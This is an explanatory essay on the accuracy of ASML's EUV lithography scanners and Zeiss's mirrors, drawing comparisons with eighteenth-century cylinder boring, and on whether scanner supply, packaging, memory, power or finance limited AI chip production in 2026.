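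Before the scanner prints a layer, it has to find the one beneath. ASML's machines have two wafer tables, so sensors can measure one wafer while the scanner prints another. The sensors look for marks left by earlier layers. A wafer has tens of these marks, according to ASML's *Aligning lithography to the nanometer*. The scanner uses their positions to work out how the wafer has shifted, turned or stretched. It then corrects the movement of the stage and the settings of the mirrors for that wafer, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*.

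Wilkinson made his bar so thick that it hardly bent. Nothing is stiff enough to avoid bending at the scale of a nanometre, and the journalist René Raaijmakers compares a scanner to a pudding, in which the lenses, frame, stage and wafer all flex. ASML therefore measures the errors and corrects them while the machine runs.

### One part in 300 million

*Overlay* is how closely one printed layer lines up with the layer beneath it. If overlay is poor, a wire may miss the contact it is meant to touch. The specifications below are for ASML's two most recent standard machines and its newest High NA machine.

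| | NXE:3600D | NXE:3800E | EXE:5200B (High NA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical aperture | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Smallest feature in one exposure | 13 nm | 13 nm | 8 nm |
| Overlay | 1.1 nm | 0.9 nm | 0.7 nm |
| Wafers an hour | 160 | 220 | 135 to 175 |

The overlay figures come from van Gerven's *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* and, for the High NA machine, his *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (2025). The second article gives 175 wafers an hour as part of the acceptance test, while Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end* reports that the machine reached 135. The two figures may assume different amounts of light per wafer. Chipmakers already use High NA in production. ASML reported in 2026 that Intel had processed more than a million wafers with it, including test wafers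 and wafers on which it printed some layers of a commercial processor.

An overlay error of one nanometre on a wafer 300 millimetres wide is one part in 300 million. Boulton's comparison with a shilling implies an error of about one part in 1,100 for the Tipton cylinder, so the scanner is about 270,000 times as accurate in proportion to size.

The comparison overstates the scanner's accuracy, because the scanner never has to measure 300 millimetres without reference marks. It aligns itself to marks on each wafer and prints no more than 33 millimetres at a time. An error of one nanometre in 33 millimetres is one part in 33 million. The figures in the table also describe the machine under test conditions. According to ASML (2023), the NXE:3600D beat its specification in factory tests, with an overlay of about 0.8 nanometres, but its overlay on real products was 1.7 nanometres. Real wafers have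 been through many other processes, which can bend them and deform the marks.

Even so, an error of one nanometre is very small. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts in a million for each degree Celsius, so a 300-millimetre wafer grows by 0.8 nanometres if it warms by a thousandth of a degree. The heat of someone's fingers could disturb Whitworth's measurements to a millionth of an inch, and a scanner similarly has to allow for heat from its own light. ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* explains that the light warms the optics by thousandths of a degree, enough to ruin chips, and that thousands of small motors shift the lenses or mirrors to compensate.

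### How accurate the mirrors have to be

Perfect optics focus light to a point in perfectly spherical waves. The *wavefront error* is how far the real waves depart from that shape. Sommargren, Phillion and Campbell (1999), in *Sub-nanometer Interferometry for Aspheric Mirror Fabrication*, set the limit for EUV optics at a fourteenth of the 13.5-nanometre wavelength, or about 0.96 nanometres. This is an rms (root mean square) figure, a kind of average size of the error over the whole surface.

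The six mirrors share this allowance. If their errors are independent, some cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of mirrors. Each mirror can therefore add 0.96 ÷ √6, or about 0.39 nanometres. A bump on a mirror shortens the light's path on the way in and again on the way out, so the error is twice the bump's height. That leaves about 0.2 nanometres for each mirror's surface, roughly the width of one silicon atom. Sommargren and colleagues did the same calculation for four mirrors and got 0.25 nanometres.

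Zeiss does much better than this. Migura gives a surface error of under 0.05 nanometres for the mirrors of the 0.33 NA machines, down from 0.35, 0.25 and 0.14 in three earlier generations of EUV tool. Wischmeier, Graeupner and colleagues (2021) give about 0.02 nanometres for High NA mirrors. That figure may have been a target, since Kaumanns and colleagues later promised only an error under 0.1.

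A fourteenth of the wavelength is too loose a limit for a scanner. It is the usual test of whether an image is nearly as sharp as physics allows, but a scanner also has to place each line precisely, and it works close to the limit of what its optics can resolve. Naulleau (1999) gave a tolerance of about 0.02 of a wavelength, or 0.27 nanometres, for the whole system. Divided among six mirrors in the same way, this allows each surface an error of 0.055 nanometres, close to the figure Zeiss gives for the 0.33 machines.

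Zeiss says that if one of its mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be about 0.1 millimetres high, while ASML says 1 millimetre. Migura's version of the comparison starts from an average surface error of 0.05 nanometres. This may explain the difference, because the highest point on a rough surface is usually several times the average. At that scale, the highest bump would probably be between the two figures.

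The mirrors must also be aimed very precisely. Kaumanns and colleagues say that High NA mirrors hold their tilt to within a tenth of a billionth of a radian, about the angle a golf ball on the Moon would cover when seen from Earth.

### How Zeiss makes and measures a mirror

Gräupner, Kürz and colleagues (2021), in *High NA EUV optics preparing lithography for the next big step*, list the stages of making a mirror as grinding, polishing, ion-beam figuring and coating. Grinding gives the mirror its rough shape, and computer-controlled polishing brings it closer to the final one. In ion-beam figuring, a narrow beam of charged atoms knocks material off one small spot at a time, staying longer where the surface is too high. After each pass, engineers measure the mirror and work out what to remove next. One High NA mirror in the presentation had an error of 0.5 nanometres after its first round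 of polishing and needed many more rounds.

The coating must be just as precise. Zeiss controls the thickness of the layers to within 0.2 per cent, or about 0.014 nanometres for each pair. This thickness determines which wavelength a mirror reflects best, so if it varied much from mirror to mirror, each would reflect a slightly different wavelength and little light would get past them all.

Engineers measure a mirror with an interferometer, which splits light into two beams, reflects one off the mirror and compares it with the other. Where the surface is too high or too low, the waves in the two beams are out of step. Any error in the shape of the second beam, the reference, looks like an error in the mirror.

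A mirror can be no more accurate than the instrument that checks it. Suppose that at some point the mirror is wrong by *m* and the reference by *r*. The instrument shows only the difference, *m* − *r*, so the engineers polish until it shows zero. The mirror then has the same error as the reference, and the engineers can't correct that error because the instrument doesn't show it.

Sommargren and colleagues calculated that if the instrument's picture of the mirror were distorted by only 0.1 per cent at the edge, polishing would put an error of 0.6 nanometres into a perfectly good mirror. That is three times the limit from the six-mirror sum, and nobody might notice it until all the scanner's mirrors were in place.

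They avoided the need for a reference surface by using light from a tiny hole, in this case the end of an optical fibre. Light leaving a hole hardly wider than its own wavelength spreads out in almost perfectly spherical waves, whatever the quality of the lenses that sent it there. Like Whitworth's three plates, the method needs no accurate object to start from. They calculated that the waves from a suitable hole depart from a true sphere by less than a millionth of a wavelength.

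The rest of the instrument was less accurate. Light from the mirror still had to pass through a lens to reach the camera, and an ordinary lens could add an error of 0.21 nanometres. The team measured an error of 0.55 nanometres in one mirror, while the firm that polished it measured 0.44 with the same kind of instrument. The team estimated in 1999 that the instrument was accurate to about 0.25 nanometres. That was slightly more than the 0.2 nanometres of error allowed for a mirror in a six-mirror scanner, and five times Zeiss's later figure.

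Researchers at Berkeley in California tested finished optics with EUV light, using an interferometer whose reference wave came from holes as small as 25 nanometres. SPIE's *Testing EUV optics with EUV light* gives their accuracy as 0.04 nanometres for the main kinds of error, and describes the reference wave as the greatest difficulty. The researchers checked the result without the interferometer, by printing fine patterns.

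Zeiss has since gone further, at great expense. It describes a measuring device weighing about 150 tons inside a vacuum chamber five metres across, built for High NA mirrors that are twice as large and ten times as heavy as the earlier ones. Bihr (2022) reported that the measurements had reached their final accuracy target and that the first mirrors met their specification. Enkisch (2025), in *Optics for EUV-Lithography, now and then*, identifies measurement as a particular challenge for future optics with a larger aperture or a shorter wavelength than today's.

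### Whether lithography is the right counterpart

The chip industry once doubted that the mirrors could be made accurately enough, much as Smeaton doubted the cylinder could be. Migura reports that SEMATECH, a research group run by chipmakers, surveyed experts on the next kind of lithography. In 1997 they thought the optics might stop EUV altogether, but by 2001 they expected a solution. The first smartphones with chips made by EUV still did not go on sale until 2018, partly because engineers needed many of those years to make the light source bright enough. Watt's engine also needed better valves and condensation after Wilkinson had bored its cylinder.

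Wilkinson's boring mill was easier to invent than the EUV scanner. A good ironworks of 1765 had the means to build the mill, but Zeiss held its first EUV workshop in 1995 and did not deliver optics from regular production until 2012. Money and large orders could not have produced an EUV scanner in 1996, though they might have been enough to produce an accurate cylinder in 1766.

Lithography is also only one step in making a layer. It leaves a stencil on the wafer. Etchers are the machines that remove material, as a boring mill does. The table compares the main steps.

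| Step | What has to be accurate | Where the accuracy comes from | Leading suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Size and position of the pattern | Mirrors, sensors and constant correction | ASML, with Zeiss optics |
| Mask writing | Position of the pattern on the mask | Steering of electron beams | IMS Nanofabrication, NuFlare |
| Deposition | Thickness of the added layer | Largely chemistry | Applied Materials, ASM International, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
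| Etching | Width, depth and direction of the cut | Even gas flow, voltage and temperature | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Inspection | Detection of errors a few nanometres wide | Optics and electron beams | KLA, ASML, Lasertec, Hitachi High-Tech |

Mask writing has most in common with lithography. A machine draws the pattern on the mask with beams of electrons, and every chip printed from that mask repeats any errors in the pattern, much as every screw cut on Maudslay's lathe repeated the errors of the lead screw. The scanner shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size, so an error of four nanometres on the mask becomes one nanometre on the wafer. Relative to the size of the pattern, though, the mask writer's accuracy is the same as the scanner's. Only a couple of firms sell the best mask writers. A chip factory needs far fewer of them than scanners, because one mask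 can print thousands of wafers.

The scanner is rare in combining such accuracy with speed. Electron beams can draw finer lines than it can print, but they are too slow to replace it. A wafer has almost 100 fields of five trillion spots each, or about 500 trillion spots in all. A machine that drew a billion spots a second would take nearly six days to draw one layer, while the NXE:3800E scanner takes about 16 seconds.

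Deposition can be very accurate without very accurate machinery. In atomic layer deposition, a gas reacts with the surface until it has covered every available spot, then the reaction stops. The factory pumps out the gas, lets in a second one to complete the layer, and repeats the cycle until the film is thick enough. The chemistry sets the thickness of each layer, so the machine mainly has to supply clean gas and an even temperature.

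Etching is harder to control. Usually, an electric field drives charged atoms straight down into the gaps in the stencil. Some holes in memory chips are more than fifty times as deep as they are wide. If the atoms arrive a tenth of a degree off vertical, the bottom of a hole 5,000 nanometres deep will be about 9 nanometres out of place, several times the scanner's overlay error. Etching therefore needs great accuracy too, but several large firms can achieve it by keeping conditions even across the wafer rather than by making near-perfect parts.

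A factory can't correct an error it can't detect, so inspection limits the other steps as the interferometer limits the mirrors. ASML's *Measuring accuracy* says that a defect a couple of nanometres wide can ruin a chip. Electron beams can find defects that small, but factories use them more sparingly than optical instruments because they are slower. Optical instruments on the production line measure overlay and send the results to the scanner, which makes adjustments for the wafers that follow. Masks need their own inspection machines. Zeiss sells one that checks how EUV masks will print (Zeiss, 2025), and few firms make anything similar.

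Accuracy that few firms can supply therefore matters in mask writing and some kinds of inspection as well as in lithography. ASML's DUV machines also line up layers to within about a nanometre, so overlay is not what makes the EUV scanner unusual. Nikon and Canon, once ASML's main rivals, still make DUV machines, but neither sells an EUV scanner. The scarcest parts for EUV are Zeiss's mirrors, and *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (James, 2026) reports that ASML's latest annual report lists Zeiss's capacity as a limit on ASML's own output. The head of Zeiss thinks China is still about 15 years behind in EUV, according to *Machine EUV* (Rahmoune, 2026), though his company has an interest in seeming hard to copy.

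## Whether lithography machines limit the supply of AI chips

ASML and Zeiss can make an EUV scanner accurate enough for the finest chips, but chipmakers now want more scanners than the two companies plan to build. The largest buyer is TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by Nvidia, Apple and others. The memory makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are also buying scanners. Most of the new demand comes from data centres that train and run AI models.

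In 2026 people in the industry disagreed about what was limiting the supply of AI chips. Some blamed ASML's output, some blamed Zeiss's mirrors, and others blamed shortages of memory, packaging, electricity or money.

### ASML's order book

In July ASML (2026) announced that it would increase its output by 30 per cent in 2027 and was looking into a further 30 per cent in 2028. The table gives the corresponding figures for its standard EUV scanners and for immersion DUV machines, the most advanced of the older type.

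| Machines a year | 2026 | 2027, planned | 2028, under study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EUV | about 65 | about 85 | about 110 |
| Immersion DUV | about 130 | about 170 | about 220 |

ASML had already raised these plans once. It had earlier expected to deliver at least 60 standard EUV scanners in 2026 and to be able to build at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

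In April ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promised shareholders that the company would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". On 14 October he said that supply in both 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers" (Ingham, 2026, *Europe's most valuable company says it cannot build chip kit fast enough*). According to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, ASML was by then considering perhaps a dozen more EUV machines for 2028.

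Han Dieperink, an investor whose firm owns ASML shares, said that ASML "is now the bottleneck". Fouquet's claim was narrower. Scanners and other inputs can be in short supply at the same time, and in that case more scanners alone would not produce more AI chips.

The number of machines also understates how fast capacity is growing. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the models it will ship in 2027 are faster, so 30 per cent more machines will add about 45 per cent more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines did. That makes the average new scanner about 12 per cent faster. ASML also sells upgrades for scanners already in factories. It has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source that should let a scanner print about 330 wafers an hour by 2031, up from 220 on the NXE:3800E, so each set of mirrors would produce more wafers.

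Orders may exaggerate how many machines customers need, because a chipmaker that fears a shortage has a reason to ask for too many. C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, has the same problem with his own customers. He believes each one is honest about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth". ASML now asks for down payments that Dassen called "enough to hurt" a customer who cancels. It is not yet taking orders for 2029 and 2030, although some customers want to place them. The down payments make it more likely that the orders are real, though a chipmaker afraid of losing its place in the queue might still order more than it needs.

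### Zeiss's mirrors or ASML's assembly halls

In July, Li (2026) wrote in *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* that Zeiss was expanding in Germany to relieve "a critical constraint on ASML's lithography output". ASML's annual report also lists Zeiss's capacity as a limit. But JPMorgan analysts who met Dassen in September concluded that the limit was how fast ASML could assemble EUV machines, according to KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*. Fouquet said in October that ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the limiting factor.

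ASML depends on Zeiss. Dassen said in July that ASML would stop building an older scanner, the NXE:3600D, at about the end of 2026 because the Zeiss optical system it needs would run out. That was a planned change of model, not a sign that Zeiss had fallen behind. TechSpot reports that EUV has about 200 main suppliers and some 2,000 companies in the wider supply chain, and argues that ASML cannot raise output just by spending more on assembly plants.

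ASML's actions fit the JPMorgan account better. It is trying to shorten assembly times, which would achieve little if half-built scanners were waiting for mirrors. It also found room for 110 machines a year in its existing clean rooms, while the first phase of its new site in Eindhoven will not open until 2029. Still, the JPMorgan note and Fouquet's denial both rest on statements by ASML's managers, who have reason to reassure investors. If ASML tries to build many more than 110 machines a year, Zeiss could become the limit even if it was not one in 2026.

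### Why TSMC did not expect a shortage

On TSMC's July earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), finance chief Wendell Huang said the company worked with toolmakers well in advance and did not foresee any bottlenecks to its expansion plans. On the same call, Wei described the gap between demand and supply as "very big".

The two statements are compatible. Huang was talking about TSMC's plans, which it makes with its toolmakers. A company can receive every scanner it ordered and still be unable to make all the chips its customers want.

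TSMC also has advantages over its rivals. Morgan Stanley expects it to remain ASML's largest EUV customer, and another broker, Aletheia Capital, expects it to keep upgrading the scanners it owns, according to TrendForce. TSMC is also converting equipment from its 5-nanometre lines to make 3-nanometre chips, which are in greater demand. Huang's statement is therefore good evidence about TSMC but weak evidence about smaller buyers, who may wait longer for machines.

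New scanners also need factories to house them. Wei said that developing a new generation of chips, building the capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's October call, the company has nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide. A new 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2028.

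By October TSMC was less confident. 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* that the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 and that chipmaking equipment was still scarce. TSMC's capacity has historically grown by about 5 to 9 per cent a year. ASML's 45 per cent is consistent with this because it describes only the machines ASML adds in a year, not all the machines in use.

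### Packaging and memory

An AI processor can't be used until a packaging plant has mounted it on a common base with its memory. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". When an analyst asked about a rival packaging method from Intel, Wei welcomed it because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

That answer is the best evidence that scanners were not the only limit on the supply of AI chips in mid-2026. If TSMC had been short only of wafers, a competitor's packaging would not have helped it sell more wafers.

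Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC now makes packages with five times the largest area a standard scanner can print at once, and it is developing packages with fourteen times that area. By area alone, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most 16 of the smaller packages or 5 of the larger, and fewer fit in practice because the wafer is round. TSMC expects to spend $60–64 billion on new capacity in 2026, of which 10 to 20 per cent, or roughly $6–13 billion, will go to packaging, testing, mask making and similar work. Wei said that test machines were scarce too.

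Memory chips were also in short supply. ASML expected its sales of machines to memory makers to rise by more than 75 per cent in 2026, and those to makers of advanced processors by just over 25 per cent. Fouquet said that shortages had pushed up the prices of ordinary memory and of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that sits beside an AI processor.

Profit margins give a rough idea of which shortage was worst, since buyers pay most for whatever they lack. Wei said he was jealous of a memory company with an 86 per cent gross margin (the share of sales left after the cost of making the goods). TSMC's was 67.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and ASML's was 54 per cent. By that measure memory was the scarcest and scanners the least scarce. But ASML takes orders long before delivery, so its price rises will mostly take effect in 2027 and 2028, and Wei said TSMC deliberately avoided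 sudden large price increases.

Memory makers also need scanners. They accounted for 49 per cent of ASML's machine sales in the second quarter, so a shortage of scanners may be causing part of the memory shortage.

### Electricity and money

A rough calculation suggests that one EUV scanner could produce about 1.4 million AI chips a year. If a wafer of AI processors needs 20 EUV layers and holds 60 very large chips, a scanner that prints 220 wafers an hour, one layer at a time, could print 660 chips an hour. Actual output would be lower because factories often use more light than the specification assumes, stop for maintenance and throw away faulty chips. The annual figure assumes that these losses cut output to a quarter.

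If each chip and its cooling used a kilowatt, those chips would need 1.4 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The same servers contain memory, ordinary processors and network chips, many of which also need EUV layers. If these took four times as much scanner time as the AI processors, one scanner could support chip production for about 0.3 gigawatts of data centres a year, and the 85 scanners planned for 2027 could support about 25 gigawatts.

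The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. That would raise their average power demand by about 10 gigawatts a year. If power supplies grow no faster than that, a shortage of electricity could come before a shortage of scanners. However, many of the new scanners will make chips for phones and ordinary computers, the forecast predates the 2026 orders, and my factor of four is a guess.

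TSMC thinks electricity is not yet the limit. It checks the progress of its customers' data centres and sent a team to the United States to look at power supplies and building sites. In October it said demand still exceeded supply after allowing for power and for its customers' finances. TSMC benefits from saying so, but it is also spending tens of billions of dollars based on that belief.

Investors were more worried about financing. ASML's shares fell 5 per cent on 15 October in a wider sell-off, and the cost of insuring against defaults by American technology companies reached a record. ASML's share price had fallen from more than 45 times its expected earnings in June to about 30 times. Forecasts of TSMC's spending in 2027 were still rising, to $85 billion at Goldman Sachs and $90 billion at UBS. If finance ran short, scanners would not stay scarce for long, because customers who could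 not borrow would order fewer of them.

Packaging and memory appear to be the tightest limits on the supply of AI chips in mid-2026. Scanners are more likely to be the main limit in 2027 and 2028, if customers don't run short of money or electricity.

### Making one accurately and making enough

Two separate problems slowed Watt's engine builders. In 1769 nobody could supply a large cylinder for the engine at Kinneil that was properly round. Thirty years later the firm could bore one accurately at Soho, but a 64-inch cylinder took 27½ days.

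Most of the shortages of 2026 were of the second kind. Wei said that power-management chips, which control the electricity inside data centres, were scarce, although factories make them with old 90- or even 180-nanometre processes. Many companies can print features that large. Packaging and testing were also in short supply, although they need far less accuracy than lithography.

ASML already sells more accurate scanners, called High NA. Its *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel is selling processors with some layers printed on these machines, and that the yield (the share of chips that work) matches that of the standard EUV machines. But ASML sold only one High NA machine in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC plans to start using them in 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production.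 Each High NA exposure covers only half the usual area, a problem that should ease with the larger masks TSMC plans to adopt in 2031.

TSMC can wait because a factory can print finer lines with a standard scanner by exposing a layer more than once. In this method, called *multi-patterning*, the factory prints some of the lines, shifts the pattern slightly and prints the rest in between. Each extra exposure takes scanner time, so a factory that chooses the less accurate machine pays less per scanner but needs more of them.

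### China without EUV

China is the closest we have to a test of what happens when a country cannot buy the most accurate machines. ASML is not allowed to sell EUV scanners to China, but it has sold many DUV machines there and expects the country to provide about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales.

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses multi-patterning on DUV scanners. In September 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made. TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018. In December 2025 TechInsights found a denser SMIC chip in another Huawei phone, though it still lagged behind the 5-nanometre chips of TSMC and Samsung.

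China could make advanced chips without EUV, but the lack of it made them expensive. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for 5- and 7-nanometre products and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. If those were prices per wafer, each working chip cost more than four times as much as one of TSMC's.

Multi-patterning lowers yield because it adds steps, and any step can ruin a chip. If 30 extra steps each succeed 99 per cent of the time, only 74 per cent of chips survive them all (0.99^30). Yield improves with practice. A year later the same newspaper reported that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had risen from about 20 per cent to nearly 40 per cent, which would nearly halve the cost of each working chip.

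The figures are uncertain because they came from unnamed sources and because TechInsights found that some of Huawei's AI chips contained parts made by TSMC. The effect of the lithography restrictions is also hard to isolate, since the United States restricted sales of other chipmaking machines and of high-bandwidth memory too. China still had some accurate scanners, as ASML's DUV machines can also line up layers to within about a nanometre.

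China is trying to build its own EUV scanner. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. According to Reuters, the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because the team had struggled to obtain optics like Zeiss's.

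If that report is right, China has the problem Watt had at Kinneil, because it cannot yet get even one set of mirrors that is accurate enough. TechSpot reported in September 2026 that China was still not close to an alternative to EUV.

### Whether AI speeds up the making of chips

Steam engines helped make more and better steam engines, and there would be a similar feedback loop in chipmaking if AI made it quicker to build the scanners that print AI chips.

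Fouquet said in 2026 that "the AI effect on society and industry" would take 10 to 15 years. He was not estimating how much AI would speed up the delivery of a scanner or a mirror, though people sometimes read his remark as a forecast for chipmaking.

The best-documented gains are in designing masks. Light spreads as it passes through the optics, so engineers distort the pattern on the mask to make the printed one come out right. Nvidia estimates that calculating these distortions for a typical set of masks can take 30 million hours or more of processor time. In 2023 it announced cuLitho, software that does the calculations on Nvidia chips and that the company says is up to 40 times as fast. A year later Nvidia said that generative AI had doubled the software's speed and that TSMC was putting it into production.

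Chips printed by scanners now help to design the masks for later chips. But most of Nvidia's gain came from faster chips rather than from AI, and the company was advertising its own product. Masks were also not the bottleneck in 2026. Designing them faster may bring a new chip to market sooner, but it would not give TSMC more packaging capacity or ASML more scanners.

In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French company Mistral AI, partly to use AI more widely in its products, research and operations. Software might also help Zeiss decide where to polish a mirror next, so that it needs fewer rounds of polishing and measuring, but each round would still take time on real machines.

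AI can improve without more scanners. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. He added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Printing the chips for a large training run takes little of a scanner's time. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, like a leading Nvidia chip of 2022, and training uses a third of that capacity. A three-month training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 38,000 chips. At the reduced rate in the electricity calculation, one scanner could print their processor layers in about ten days.

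Cornish engineers likewise more than doubled the work their engines got from a bushel of coal, mainly by using steam better. But a shortage of chips can still slow AI, because companies also need them to run experiments and serve their users. Kaplan himself called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better algorithms may even increase the demand for chips. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Watt's more efficient engine had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power.

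### How far the comparison with machine tools goes

In *Technological change in ICT*, Bresnahan (2019) took Rosenberg's account of how toolmakers spread improvements between industries and applied it to computing. He found that the account works well where the main customer is a technologist, but not in commercial markets, where most of the value arises. He was writing about computing in general, so applying his conclusion to lithography scanners and AI extends it.

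The market for lithography scanners resembles the early market for machine tools in some respects. ASML sells to a few chipmakers whose engineers understand the machine, and TSMC works with ASML to make High NA scanners suitable for production. The same scanner can print layers of phone processors, AI processors or memory chips. Phones provided an early market for EUV, as cotton mills did for the planing machine, and AI companies later benefited from a tool that phone sales had helped to pay for. In the second quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, which includes AI, accounted for 66 per cent of TSMC's revenue and smartphones for 22 per cent.

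The comparison is weaker on the supply side. Rosenberg and Bresnahan both had in mind competing suppliers who learn from one another. Victorian Britain had hundreds of engine and machine makers, and a skilled mechanic could start a firm in one room. Only ASML makes EUV scanners, and Fouquet thinks their growing complexity has increased its lead. A shortage of planing machines in the 1840s would have attracted new makers within a few years, but a shortage of EUV scanners is likely to last longer because it mostly brings ASML more orders and higher prices.

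Bresnahan's point about commercial markets applies to the companies that buy AI. Hospitals, banks and shops have to find uses for AI that people will pay for, and a better lithography scanner cannot find those uses for them. Some investors had the same worry in October, when they doubted that data centres would earn enough to justify the spending.
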